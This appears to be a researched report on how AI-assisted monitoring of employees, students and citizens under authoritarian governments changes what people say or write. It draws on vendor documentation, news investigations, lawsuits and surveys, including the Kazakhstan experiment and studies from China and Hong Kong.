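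Her words go into a hidden folder in her mailbox, as Jay_Cotton (2025) explains in *Copilot Retention, Auditing and eDiscovery*, a post on Microsoft's community site. Investigators can search that folder with eDiscovery, a tool for finding evidence for legal cases. According to Microsoft's documentation, they can also export what they find and prevent its deletion. The employer sets how long to keep prompts and responses, and if several policies cover the same data, the longest period applies. The employer can also apply such policies to some other companies' products, and Microsoft lists ChatGPT Enterprise among them.

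Microsoft's *Configure a communication compliance policy* describes how an employer can have software send her question to a reviewer, so that no one has to search for it. An administrator chooses which staff to cover, who will review their prompts, and what to look for, such as particular keywords. When a prompt matches, its full text appears in the reviewers' queue. If the administrator sets no conditions and a review rate of 100 per cent, the reviewers receive every exchange. Microsoft suggests this as a way to learn how people are using Copilot, and warns that it could fill the organisation's storage.

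By default, the system replaces usernames with pseudonyms, and only people with certain roles can investigate matches. But it can look for harassment and threats, so if the employee pasted in an abusive message from her manager and asked how to respond, the software might flag her prompt for containing the abuse.

Anthropic launched a different kind of tool in November 2026. The company's *Get started with smart reports* explains that an administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days, and can add questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's conversations with it, sorts them by type of work and cost, and writes a report. Managers can open individual sessions and read a one-paragraph summary of each. The feature and a separate setting that lets viewers reveal names are both off by default, and the system logs each time someone reveals names. The reports go well beyond the usage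 figures in *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans*, which cover activity, adoption and spending.

Anthropic blocks managers from using smart reports to ask about certain topics, and employers cannot turn the block off. The topics include union organising, conversations between colleagues about pay, harassment complaints, whistleblowing, political views and feelings about a named person. If Claude detects one of these topics in a session, it counts the session in the totals but does not summarise it. Anthropic also warns employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

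This protects speech better than a general promise of privacy, because it covers the subjects people have most reason to hide from an employer. But it depends on Claude recognising those subjects. An employee who asks for help making a spreadsheet of her team's unpaid hours may be preparing a complaint, but the request looks like ordinary office work. Anthropic's promise to leave out individual sessions and names also covers only personal conversations. If a session about whistleblowing appeared in a list without a summary, the missing summary might make a manager curious.

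Hiding names may not keep workers anonymous, either. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, questions how secure the anonymity will be and points out that ordinary language models had identified people in an earlier dataset that Anthropic released as anonymous. In a team of six, a manager may be able to guess who had a conversation from its subject alone.

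Documentation can show what an employer is able to read, but not whether anyone has held back because of it. In *Can My Boss See This?*, Heil (2026) says people at his Copilot workshops keep asking him the question in the title. He suspects that those who are unsure of the answer choose safer prompts and try fewer things, though he admits he can't know what they are thinking. Some workers may turn to other tools instead. In a survey reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employer had banned. They may have wanted privacy, or simply preferred the banned tools.

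### Keeping quiet about saved time

*Working with AI* (2026), an Anthropic study based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, touches on workers' fear of being seen. Heil quotes its passages on monitoring. One supervisor began each day with an AI report on the output and errors of his 12 team members, and asked them about any hour in which they had slowed down. One executive worried about a "panopticon effect". Another thought people now want their work to be "legible to the agents your manager uses".

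That last remark describes anticipatory compliance well. But all three speakers were supervisors or executives, so they were describing how monitoring might look to other people. The companies were also Anthropic's customers, not a random sample. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* (Cawley, 2026) covered the study under a headline about workers who can feel watched. The quoted remarks support the headline, but they do not show that anyone stopped speaking.

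Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that one executive found employees would not say how much time AI was saving them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. This is the study's clearest example of silence, though it has little to do with surveillance. The employees had good reason to keep quiet. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 per cent increased the company's output and 19 per cent cut its costs, while only 7 per cent benefited employees directly.

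This counts as self-censorship, but the employees feared more work, and they would have kept the same secret from a human supervisor. AI monitoring makes such a secret harder to keep. Anthropic's smart reports pick out sessions that score highly on several measures, including time saved, so a manager could learn what employees had chosen not to mention. Employees might then stop using the company's assistant for the tasks where it helps them most.

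### What employers gain

Employers have legitimate reasons to monitor some of what their staff do. They need to stop people stealing customer records, and someone who reports harassment is more likely to be believed if the messages still exist. Executives in Anthropic's study thought monitoring could give workers more accurate feedback. Negrón, though critical of the industry, told the AP that many employers use these tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them.

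The evidence is strongest on theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to search sales records for signs of staff theft. Because the restaurants adopted it at different times, the study could compare those that already had it with those that did not. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because the restaurants replaced them. Waiters also earned more in legitimate tips.

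The wider evidence on performance is much less favourable to monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. An average effect of zero could combine gains in some workplaces with losses in others, so it doesn't contradict the restaurant study. But employers can't assume that monitoring will improve performance.

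AI might do better than the older systems in that analysis because it can judge a call's content as well as its length. But it has to be good enough for managers to rely on. At one company in Anthropic's study, AI scored customer-service conversations on dozens of measures, but managers did not take the scores seriously because they came from a two-year-old model. Staff who don't know that their managers ignore the scores may still tailor every call to score well, so the company gets conformity without useful feedback.

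An experiment in a Chinese mobile phone factory suggests one way that watching people can make them less productive. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein placed student researchers on the production lines as ordinary workers. The students learned that workers had found faster ways to do the job but hid them when managers could see, partly to avoid having to explain them. Bernstein then hung curtains around some lines, so workers could see one another but managers could not easily watch them. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

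The factory's managers watched workers' hands rather than reading their messages, so the gain may not be the same size in an office. But the factory workers, like the employees who kept quiet about their saved hours, hid better ways of working from the people who could have spread them.

The restaurants' software, by contrast, checked sales records and did not read what waiters wrote to one another. An employer worried about theft can likewise monitor the till or the customer database without giving anyone a reason to delete a complaint.

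## How monitoring and AI detection change what students write

American schools use AI to monitor students for safety and for cheating. Safety software scans their documents, messages and searches for signs that they may hurt themselves or someone else. Cheating software estimates whether AI wrote an essay or monitors students while they take a test. Students may avoid writing about their own lives because of the safety software, and may write their essays for class differently because of the cheating software.

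### From a phrase to the principal's office

Gaggle, one of the main safety products, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed sell similar software. The Seattle Times and the AP investigated how Gaggle works in Vancouver, Washington, in a story carried by the Hechinger Report. An algorithm scans what students type or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it detects a possible sign of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at Gaggle, who decides whether to alert the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle calls the school, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

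Monitoring can also lead to arrest. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied in the school's chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment".

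Deleting a message may not protect the student who wrote it. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed had already recorded it, and a student journalist told Lurye that "they were taken away like five minutes later". *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) discusses *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a case about a school that based a punishment on email drafts written off campus. Many people write an angry draft to find out what they think and then throw it away, but a student who knows that software scans drafts has to censor herself before she starts typing.

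### How often the alerts are wrong

Companies don't publish how often their alerts are false, so the best figures come from districts that kept their own records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Lurye found that school officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of them as non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Gaggle flagged one student, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted a photography class's pictures after mistakenly detecting nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The district says it later adjusted the settings.

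The two-thirds figure is the share of alerts that were wrong. Gaggle probably flagged only a tiny share of innocent writing, but students notice when a classmate leaves the room and never see the thousands of essays that pass without comment.

In Vancouver, nearly 2,200 students, about 10 per cent of the district, triggered alerts in a single year. At the district's arts school, about one in four did. One of them, Bryn Foster, had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told the reporters she was glad the school was being careful, but it could be "a bit much". A counsellor at another school said that even a false alarm let her get to know a student she might not have met. But for a student who likes writing dark stories, a one-in-four chance of an alert each year is high enough to affect what she writes.

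### What students say they hold back

The most direct evidence that monitoring silences students comes from a digital-rights group's survey, reported in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022). The survey included 348 American high-school students who said their schools monitored online activity. Forty-eight per cent of them agreed at least somewhat with the statement "I do not share my true thoughts or ideas", which was worded to give monitoring as the reason (wording in Education Week, 2022). Seventy-eight per cent said monitoring made them more careful about what they searched for.

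With that sample size, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The equivalent figures a year earlier were 58 and 80 per cent. That survey covered 420 students, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides* (2021). The ten-point fall is probably too large to be due to chance. Students may have grown used to the software, or relied on it less for personal conversations after they returned to classrooms following the pandemic.

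The question has the same flaw as the Swiss survey that asked people whether they kept quiet because of data collection, since its wording suggests a reason for the behaviour. "True thoughts" could also include insults that teachers would not want to read. And a student who keeps her opinions out of a school document may still share them on her own phone. But not every student has that option. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that poorer, Black and Hispanic students depend more on school-issued devices, so the software monitors more of their lives.

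Students with more reason to worry were more likely to say they withheld their true thoughts. Sixty per cent of students with learning differences said so, compared with 45 per cent of other students. The figure was also higher among students who had been disciplined by a school.

Later surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology give more detail on punishment than on self-censorship. *Out of Step* (2025) surveyed 1,129 students at monitored schools in the summer of 2024. Forty-five per cent said that monitoring had got them or another student into trouble, and 20 per cent that it had led the police to contact them or another student. Hundreds of people may know about the same case, so the 20 per cent figure does not show what share of students the police contacted. *Hand in Hand*, based on a survey of 1,030 students in the summer of 2025, reports that such consequences remained common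 but had not increased. Its chapter on monitoring gives no new figure for students who withhold their thoughts.

The 48 per cent figure comes from a survey conducted a few months before ChatGPT appeared. By 2024, 70 per cent of high-school students had used generative AI. The documents Gaggle flagged in Vancouver included role-play sessions with chatbots, so a school may see what a student confides to a chatbot on a school laptop.

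### Asking for help

Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop when she learned about Gaggle. She told reporters she was "too scared to be curious" and avoided even questions about her period, because she did not want the office to call her in over them.

Her story matches what teachers expect. In 2022, 66 per cent of them told the Center for Democracy & Technology that monitored students were less likely to visit websites that might help them, such as pages on mental health or coming out to their families. This is an informed guess, because teachers can't see the searches that students decide not to make. Students have some reason to worry about coming out in particular. The documents from Vancouver may have revealed to school staff that at least six students were gay, transgender or questioning their gender. The district then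 accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents in response to a records request.

The response to an alert may matter as much as who reads it. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved a life. But a student who hears that a classmate wrote about suicide and was hospitalised against his will may decide not to write about the subject at all.

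This creates a problem for the software itself, because it can find only the distress that students still put into writing:

students found = students in distress × share who write about it × share the software catches

Students who know their school accounts are monitored may stop writing about distress there, and the software can't detect what they don't write. A Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but students "find a workaround once they know they ...". Suppose 40 students in distress all write about it on their school accounts, and the software catches 90 per cent, or 36 of them. If half stop writing about it because they know about the software, it catches 18, and a better algorithm could raise that only to 20.

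Some students instead write things because they want staff to see them. In a district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to reach staff, knowing they would read the message. The former superintendent called it "that student's way of asking for help". Monitoring can therefore encourage students to disclose things they want an adult to know but cannot bring themselves to say directly.

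In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, unaware that the district was testing the monitoring software Gaggle, which reported what the student had written. Most staff surveyed there found Gaggle helpful, but the school board stopped using it in 2023 after hearing about this and other cases. Teachers at monitored schools can't honestly promise confidentiality, so students may confide less in the adults they trust most.

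### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. According to their school newspaper, The Budget (2025), they allege that since November 2023 the district had scanned every student's school Google account around the clock without suspecting anyone in particular. The students argue that this violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which restricts searches. They also say the monitoring software flagged and seized work by art and journalism students.

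Student journalists have more to lose from scanning than most of their classmates do. If a student tells a reporter about a teacher's misconduct, the reporter's notes may be stored in an account that the district's software scans. Administrators agreed in 2024 to exempt the journalists, but *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the district never honoured the agreement.

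The district denies violating anyone's rights. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, the district let its $162,000 contract with Gaggle end in summer 2025 and asked the court to dismiss many of the claims. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had switched to ManagedMethods, a similar product. The student journalists waited months for the records they requested about the switch. In summer 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open-records law. The main claims are undecided, and a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027.

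People as well as software may have discouraged the students from speaking. At the start of the 2025 school year, an official forbade the newspaper to report on the lawsuit. The students sought an emergency court order against the ban (*Memorandum and Order*, 2025), and the district withdrew the ban. The students also allege that, within hours of the district's lawyer confirming that they could cover the case, a teacher warned the editor that her adviser's job could suffer if the story ran (Lawrence Times, *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*, 2025). They call this a chilling effect, but such a threat is much more personal than software that scans everyone.

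The plaintiffs kept reporting despite this and went to court. But unlike a 14-year-old who deletes a poem, they had lawyers, a newspaper and a state law protecting student journalists.

### Evidence that monitoring keeps students safe

Schools want this software partly to deter threats, and many students accept that. In 2022, 78 per cent of students told the Center for Democracy & Technology that they were comfortable with monitoring to identify an urgent threat to others, and 66 per cent with monitoring to identify a mental health crisis. Only 29 per cent thought it unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide. Sixty-three per cent of parents believed the benefits outweighed concerns about privacy.

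Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counsellor said families often do not know their child is struggling until the school calls. In the 2022 survey, 54 per cent of teachers at monitored schools said the software had led to a student seeing a counsellor, therapist or social worker, and 78 per cent said it had flagged students for breaking school rules.

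These reports show that alerts reach students in trouble, but not how many of those students would otherwise have found help or come to harm. According to The Hechinger Report, no independent research shows that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor.

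How much alerts help also depends on what a school does with them. Owasso received 168 alerts for harassment in the 2023–24 school year, but a federal investigation found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Those families had already told the school, so detecting more harassment would not have solved that problem.

### Writing for an AI detector

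An AI-writing detector estimates how likely it is that a program wrote a text, typically by looking for patterns such as very predictable wording. The detector can't show a teacher a copied source, as a plagiarism checker can, so an innocent student can't disprove the score by showing that a match is a coincidence.

If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest work, then out of 1,000 honest essays it accuses 10 students:

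1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Suppose the same teachers also receive 200 AI-written essays, and the detector flags 160 of them along with the ten by honest students. About 94 per cent of the 170 flagged essays are then AI-written, a far higher share of correct flags than in a search for something rare, such as a planned shooting. But this does not make the ten honest students any safer, because their teachers will have learned that a flag is nearly always right and will be less inclined to believe them.

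The risk also grows with each assignment. If every honest essay had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, a student who wrote 40 during high school would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

In practice the errors would not be independent, because a student whose style resembles AI writing in September will probably still write that way in May. Some students might then face repeated accusations while most never face any. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites a 2023 Stanford article reporting that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. One likely reason is that writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. An average error rate can hide this bias. If non-native speakers wrote 200 of the 1,000 honest essays and received 6 of the 10 false flags, their false-flag rate would be 3 per cent, six times the 0.5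 per cent for everyone else.

Teachers often have to interpret a detector's score with little help. In the 2024 survey, 29 per cent said their training on students' use of generative AI had covered detection tools, and 23 per cent said it had covered how to apply the school's discipline policy. More than half of both teachers and students reported that a student had faced negative consequences for using generative AI. These reports include cases in which the student had broken the rules.

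An honest student who fears a false accusation could use simpler words, leave in a few mistakes, or cut a sentence because it sounds too polished. She would be guessing what the software flags, much as job applicants in Goergen and colleagues' experiments guessed that AI would reward analytical people, except that she would be trying to look less impressive rather than more. Figures on training and punishment don't measure how many students write this way. Researchers could find out by telling a random half of a class that a detector will check their essays, then having teachers grade all the essays without knowing which students were told.

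This self-censorship would differ from withholding an opinion, because the student could still argue whatever she liked. It could affect her ideas too, if she dropped an argument because she thought it sounded too sophisticated for her. She might also record her screen while she writes, or keep every draft, to prove the work is hers. That would protect her from the detector, but the recording would also show anything she decided to take out, such as a paragraph about her parents.

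### Sitting still for an exam

Remote proctoring software uses AI to watch students' rooms and movements during a test. In 2024, 35 per cent of teachers told the Center for Democracy & Technology that their schools used it. Sixty-one per cent of parents were concerned about it, a higher share than for any of the other five classroom technologies in the survey. Brookings describes schools that also track eye and body movements for other purposes. Europe places strict limits on software that infers students' emotions.

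Schlund and Zitek quote a student who could no longer take a test in a "natural state" because "what I think is natural, they're going to flag". A student who looks up to think, or mouths a sentence to hear how it sounds, may suppress these habits if she believes the software treats them as signs of cheating. This is anticipatory compliance with a rule she has had to guess. It could also make the exam a worse test of what she knows, since some of her attention goes to keeping still. Other students have protested and sued.

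### After they leave school

Boudreaux worries that constant surveillance makes it hard for teenagers to develop a private life and have "a space to make mistakes". If they also learn that unusual opinions attract attention, they might be slower as adults to sign a petition or criticise an official. Zuboff suggests that people may eventually adapt without deciding to, and this would apply especially well to someone who has never written on an unmonitored computer.

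But students could learn to censor themselves only on school devices. Patterson says that open expression "really can't happen on the school system's computers", and a student who agrees may express her political views on her own phone instead, just as adults separate work email from private email. Others may come to distrust monitoring and oppose it, as the Lawrence plaintiffs did.

The surveys do not show which of these is most common, because they cover students who are still at school and do not follow them afterwards. Most of the students are also too young to show long-term effects. Demand for the software rose when schools handed out laptops during the pandemic, and a child who was 12 in 2020 did not turn 18 until 2026.

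Even researchers who started a study now would struggle to find a comparison group. In 2025, 89 per cent of teachers told the Center for Democracy & Technology that their schools monitored students' online activity. One way to make a comparison would be to follow students in a district that dropped its monitoring product, as Durham did. Researchers could compare how often those who left school just before and just after the change vote, sign petitions or speak at public meetings. They would first have to rule out that the district had quietly bought another product, as Lawrence did.

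## Self-censorship under authoritarian governments

Authoritarian governments often want people to censor themselves and may make sure they know they are being watched, whereas a school whose software leads a student to delete a poem usually didn't intend this. Karpa, whose experiment in Kazakhstan provides some of the best evidence on the subject, argues that conformity in advance is the main way such governments stay in power, not a side effect of their monitoring.

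The possible penalties are also much worse than the job loss feared by an employee who deletes a complaint. An activist in Zimbabwe may fear that the state will make him disappear. In Schauer's terms, the harm from such a penalty is so great that even a tiny chance of it can outweigh the benefit of speaking.

### Finding opponents and warning everyone else

Surveillance helps an authoritarian government in two ways, which Karpa takes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts. The police can use it to identify whom to punish, and everyone else learns that the police could find them too.

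Modern dictators have reason to punish selectively, because mass repression can provoke other countries and make a government look weak. But selective punishment requires the government to know who its opponents are, and people who take the punishment as a warning stop revealing their opposition.

A government can use secret surveillance to find people, but it can't frighten them with a programme they don't know about. An authoritarian government may therefore advertise powers that a democratic one would hide. In 2019 Kazakhstan became the first country to make people install a government certificate that could decrypt traffic passing through its largest internet provider. The interception mainly targeted social media and messaging services, and it was active for only about three weeks. Karpa thinks it still showed people what the government could do. It could have kept them cautious long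 after it ended.

### A police app in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, a region of western China that is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Officials use a phone app to send it information and receive instructions. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered a November 2017 copy of the app to find out what instructions it gave officials.

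Officials enter personal details into the system, from the colour of someone's car to their height in centimetres, and the system links these to the person's national identity number. It also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors how much electricity people use and when they visit petrol stations. When officials visit Muslim families, they typically ask whether the family owns exercise equipment and how it keeps in touch with relatives abroad.

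The system flags behavior it classifies as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming more electricity than usual or leaving one's home area without police permission. The app labels 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a person does online. It also directs officers to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number or links abroad.

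Officials investigate people the system flags and use it to help compile lists of people to consider for detention. The authorities have sent some of them to "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people. They have put others under house arrest or barred them from public places. The government says that it is fighting terrorism and that it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the system flags have no clear connection with terrorism.

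AI plays a smaller role in this surveillance than one might expect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in different countries and lists the IJOP among those still expanding. Cameras that feed it use advanced computer vision, including algorithms meant to recognise Uyghur faces, but the authorities use simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to determine whom to detain. Automation has made it cheap to collect data on everyone, and the authorities can act on that data without sophisticated software to interpret it.

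Keeping quiet doesn't make a person safe from such a system. The app treats "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious, and it flags phones that have gone "off-grid". A woman who reacts to surveillance by staying at home, turning off her phone or moving to an encrypted app gives the police more reasons to visit her. Her safest course is to act normal where officials can see her, much as a worker might smile for software that scans faces for anger. This anticipatory compliance is demanding because nobody has told her what the system counts as normal.

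Officials also have reasons to comply in advance. The app scores them on how well they complete their tasks, so an officer may be reluctant to report that a flagged family is harmless.

Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to the IJOP's servers. Its analysis therefore shows which tasks the app assigned to officials in 2017, but not how often they carried them out or how residents changed their behaviour. Few independent researchers could safely ask residents about such changes.

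### Facial recognition after a protest

Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system on its metro, as a quicker way for passengers to pay. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had yet been planned. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts law enforcement and the intelligence services.

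Protesters usually gain some safety from numbers. If 5,000 people march and the police can arrest only 100 on the day, each marcher has a 2 per cent chance of arrest. If 20,000 march, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. Facial recognition weakens this protection, because the police can photograph the crowd and detain people over the following weeks. They can also pick out the organisers instead of whoever was standing nearest.

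The arrests before holidays give people who have already protested a further reason to stay at home. In Penney's example, immigration agents tell protesters that they are now in a database. The Moscow police convey the same message more forcefully by acting on it.

Even so, 141 detentions over several years is a small number for a city of more than 12 million people. Their effect on everyone else would depend on how many people heard about them, and Sania and colleagues did not study people who decided not to protest. Karpa cites Beraja and colleagues (2023) for the claim that facial recognition helps autocrats suppress unrest. But protests could become rarer because the police removed the organisers or because other people were afraid to join, and only the second is self-censorship.

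### An experiment in Kazakhstan

Karpa tested the effect of the warning directly in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after "Bloody January", a wave of protests against corruption and inequality that left over 200 people dead and led to thousands of arrests. A Kazakh polling organisation recruited participants through social media advertisements. Of the 28,201 who took part, 5,025 completed the survey and passed its quality checks.

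The survey randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read a short reminder that the government could access their online activity, another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and the third saw only standard instructions. The reminder was about government access, not AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have reacted more strongly to software that interprets what they write.

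Everyone then answered four questions in random order. Three were about whether politically sensitive actions were generally justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia waging its war in Ukraine. The survey randomly called the war either an "invasion" or a "Special Military Operation", because either name might suggest an expected answer. The fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, tested whether the reminder made people reluctant to answer questions in general. People could reply "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer", and Karpa counted the last as self-censorship.

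| Question | Refused with standard instructions | Change after the surveillance reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Protests for political change | 28.6% | +4.0 points |
| Helping Russia avoid sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 points |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 31.6% | +3.2 points |

On average, the reminder raised refusals on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on the question about working hours. The increase came mainly from the question about protest, the most dangerous of the three. The increase for the war question was only marginally significant, and the increase for the sanctions question could easily have been chance. The promise of encryption made no measurable difference, perhaps because people didn't believe it in a country that had tried to break encryption.

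The reminder mainly affected people who followed foreign media. It raised refusals by 6.1 points among the third of respondents who followed at least some, and by 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, among everyone else. People who followed foreign media were otherwise about 12 points less likely to refuse. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a shorter account of the experiment, argues that the reminder affected them more because they know how far their information departs from the official story, and so understand the risk of repeating it.

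People who followed foreign news were not necessarily dissidents. The foreign outlets included Russian, Turkish and Chinese ones as well as Western ones, and only about a third of the Russian channels that people named openly opposed their government. Unlike following foreign news, having higher education did not make a statistically significant difference to the reminder's effect. The reminder raised refusals by 3.9 points among people with higher education and 2.2 points among others.

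Karpa acknowledges that the result may also be explained by people who followed only Kazakh media already holding back so much that a reminder could add little. Roughly a third of them were refusing to answer the sensitive questions anyway. The rest could still have fallen silent, but perhaps not many of them were easily frightened.

In the Austrian experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder, students who learned facts about data collection reported weaker chilling effects. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what people know. An Austrian student may learn that companies want her data for advertising, while a Kazakh who follows foreign news may know what the police did to protesters.

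Refusals to answer can also change what other people believe about public opinion. After the reminder, the share of people who called Russia's war unjustified fell by 4.2 points, while the share who called it justified rose by 0.9. A newspaper that reported only definite answers would have put support for the war at about 37 per cent without the reminder and 40 per cent with it. The shift is small and may be partly chance, but a larger shift of this kind would make a government look more popular as people became more afraid of it.

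The experiment probably underestimates how much surveillance silences Kazakhs. The polling organisation paid participants about $1.50 each through their phone numbers, and Kazakh law requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document. Even participants who saw no reminder of surveillance could therefore have guessed that someone might trace their answers. Like the Swiss experiment, this one measured only the effect of an additional reminder on people already living under surveillance.

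### Hidden opinions in China

A frightened person may say she supports the government because she thinks refusing to answer would look disloyal. Karpa's measure would count her as speaking freely. Researchers can detect this kind of preference falsification with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements apply to them.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) compares list experiments with direct questions in an online survey in China. It covers four questions that researchers commonly use to measure support for a government. When asked directly, respondents overstated their support on all four, by 16 to 22 percentage points. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

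A later pair of list experiments found a larger gap. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but the list method yielded estimates of 50 to 70 per cent. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* attributes the difference to fear of repression and treats these estimates as an upper bound on actual support.

List experiments have not always found hidden opposition. Wenfang Tang used them in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and found no preference falsification. The lists may have offered too little anonymity because they included statements that other people could check, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week. Interviewers have also noticed people counting the statements on their fingers, which can give their answers away.

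Fear may be less common in autocracies than the Chinese figures suggest. Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compares how often people skip questions about their government with how often they skip harmless ones. In many authoritarian countries, people were no more likely than people in democracies to skip the questions about government. If fear were widespread, we would expect more of them to do so.

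But refusal rates do not count people who lie. Shen and Truex also found more self-censorship in countries where nobody can compete in an election for the top office, a group that includes China. So it is reasonable to believe both that many Chinese people hide their opinions and that people in some milder autocracies mostly do not.

The gap of 16 to 22 points in China is several times the 3.3 points in Kazakhstan, but the numbers measure different things. Karpa's figure is the extra silence that one reminder caused. The Chinese figures estimate how many people hide their views for any reason, including fear of the interviewer, the neighbours or a local official. They fit the argument that people can be deeply cautious even if one more reminder hardly affects them, but they can't show how much of that caution comes from digital surveillance, let alone from AI.

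### Hong Kong after the security law

On 30 June 2020, China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that banned secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign countries, all in vague terms. In the first six months, the police arrested at least 100 people under it, at least 24 of them on charges related to speech. Researchers can compare what people said before and after the law. However, the change was in the law and its enforcement, not in the use of AI monitoring.

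Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, checked whether tweets archived in 2019 were still online in 2022. Among accounts that were still public, Hong Kong users had deleted 34.1 per cent of their tweets, compared with 15 per cent in a random sample of Twitter users. Deletion rates were also high in Taipei (33.9 per cent), New York (28.6 per cent) and Tokyo (27.9 per cent), so Hong Kong's high rate may not be a sign of self-censorship.

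Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users may have feared the law too, because many of them travel to China and the law also covers acts outside Hong Kong. Fear of the law can't explain the figure for New York. The excess in Hong Kong is about six points rather than 19 when compared with New York and Tokyo, and some of those six points could reflect local habits.

Their evidence on what people discussed is stronger. They followed about 1,500 Hong Kong users from 2019 to mid-2022 and searched 7 million of their tweets for politically sensitive terms, which they took mainly from lists of words that Chinese chat apps censor. The share of tweets with these terms rose in the summer of 2020, dropped soon after the law took effect and never recovered. Tweets about games, music and other harmless subjects stayed fairly steady. This pattern is consistent with people avoiding politics rather than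 losing interest in Twitter.

The fall may still have had other causes. Hong Kong's 2019 protests had ended, so people had less to tweet about, and Wang and Mayer did not separate the effect of the law from that of events. The users they studied also tweeted less and less about Covid, even in March 2022, when Hong Kong had its worst wave. Perhaps these users had come to see the epidemic as a political subject, or perhaps they were following the news less closely. But the data also lacked any tweets deleted before August 2022. If most of these were old political tweets, the true fall was larger than Wang and Mayer measured.

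Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024), in *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance*, studied Facebook users over the same change in the law. Their Hong Kong survey detected no direct chilling of expression and linked fear of the law to tighter privacy and more political activity. They infer that the government's opponents had limited who could see what they did. The strength of these links depended on how much political disagreement people encountered on Facebook.

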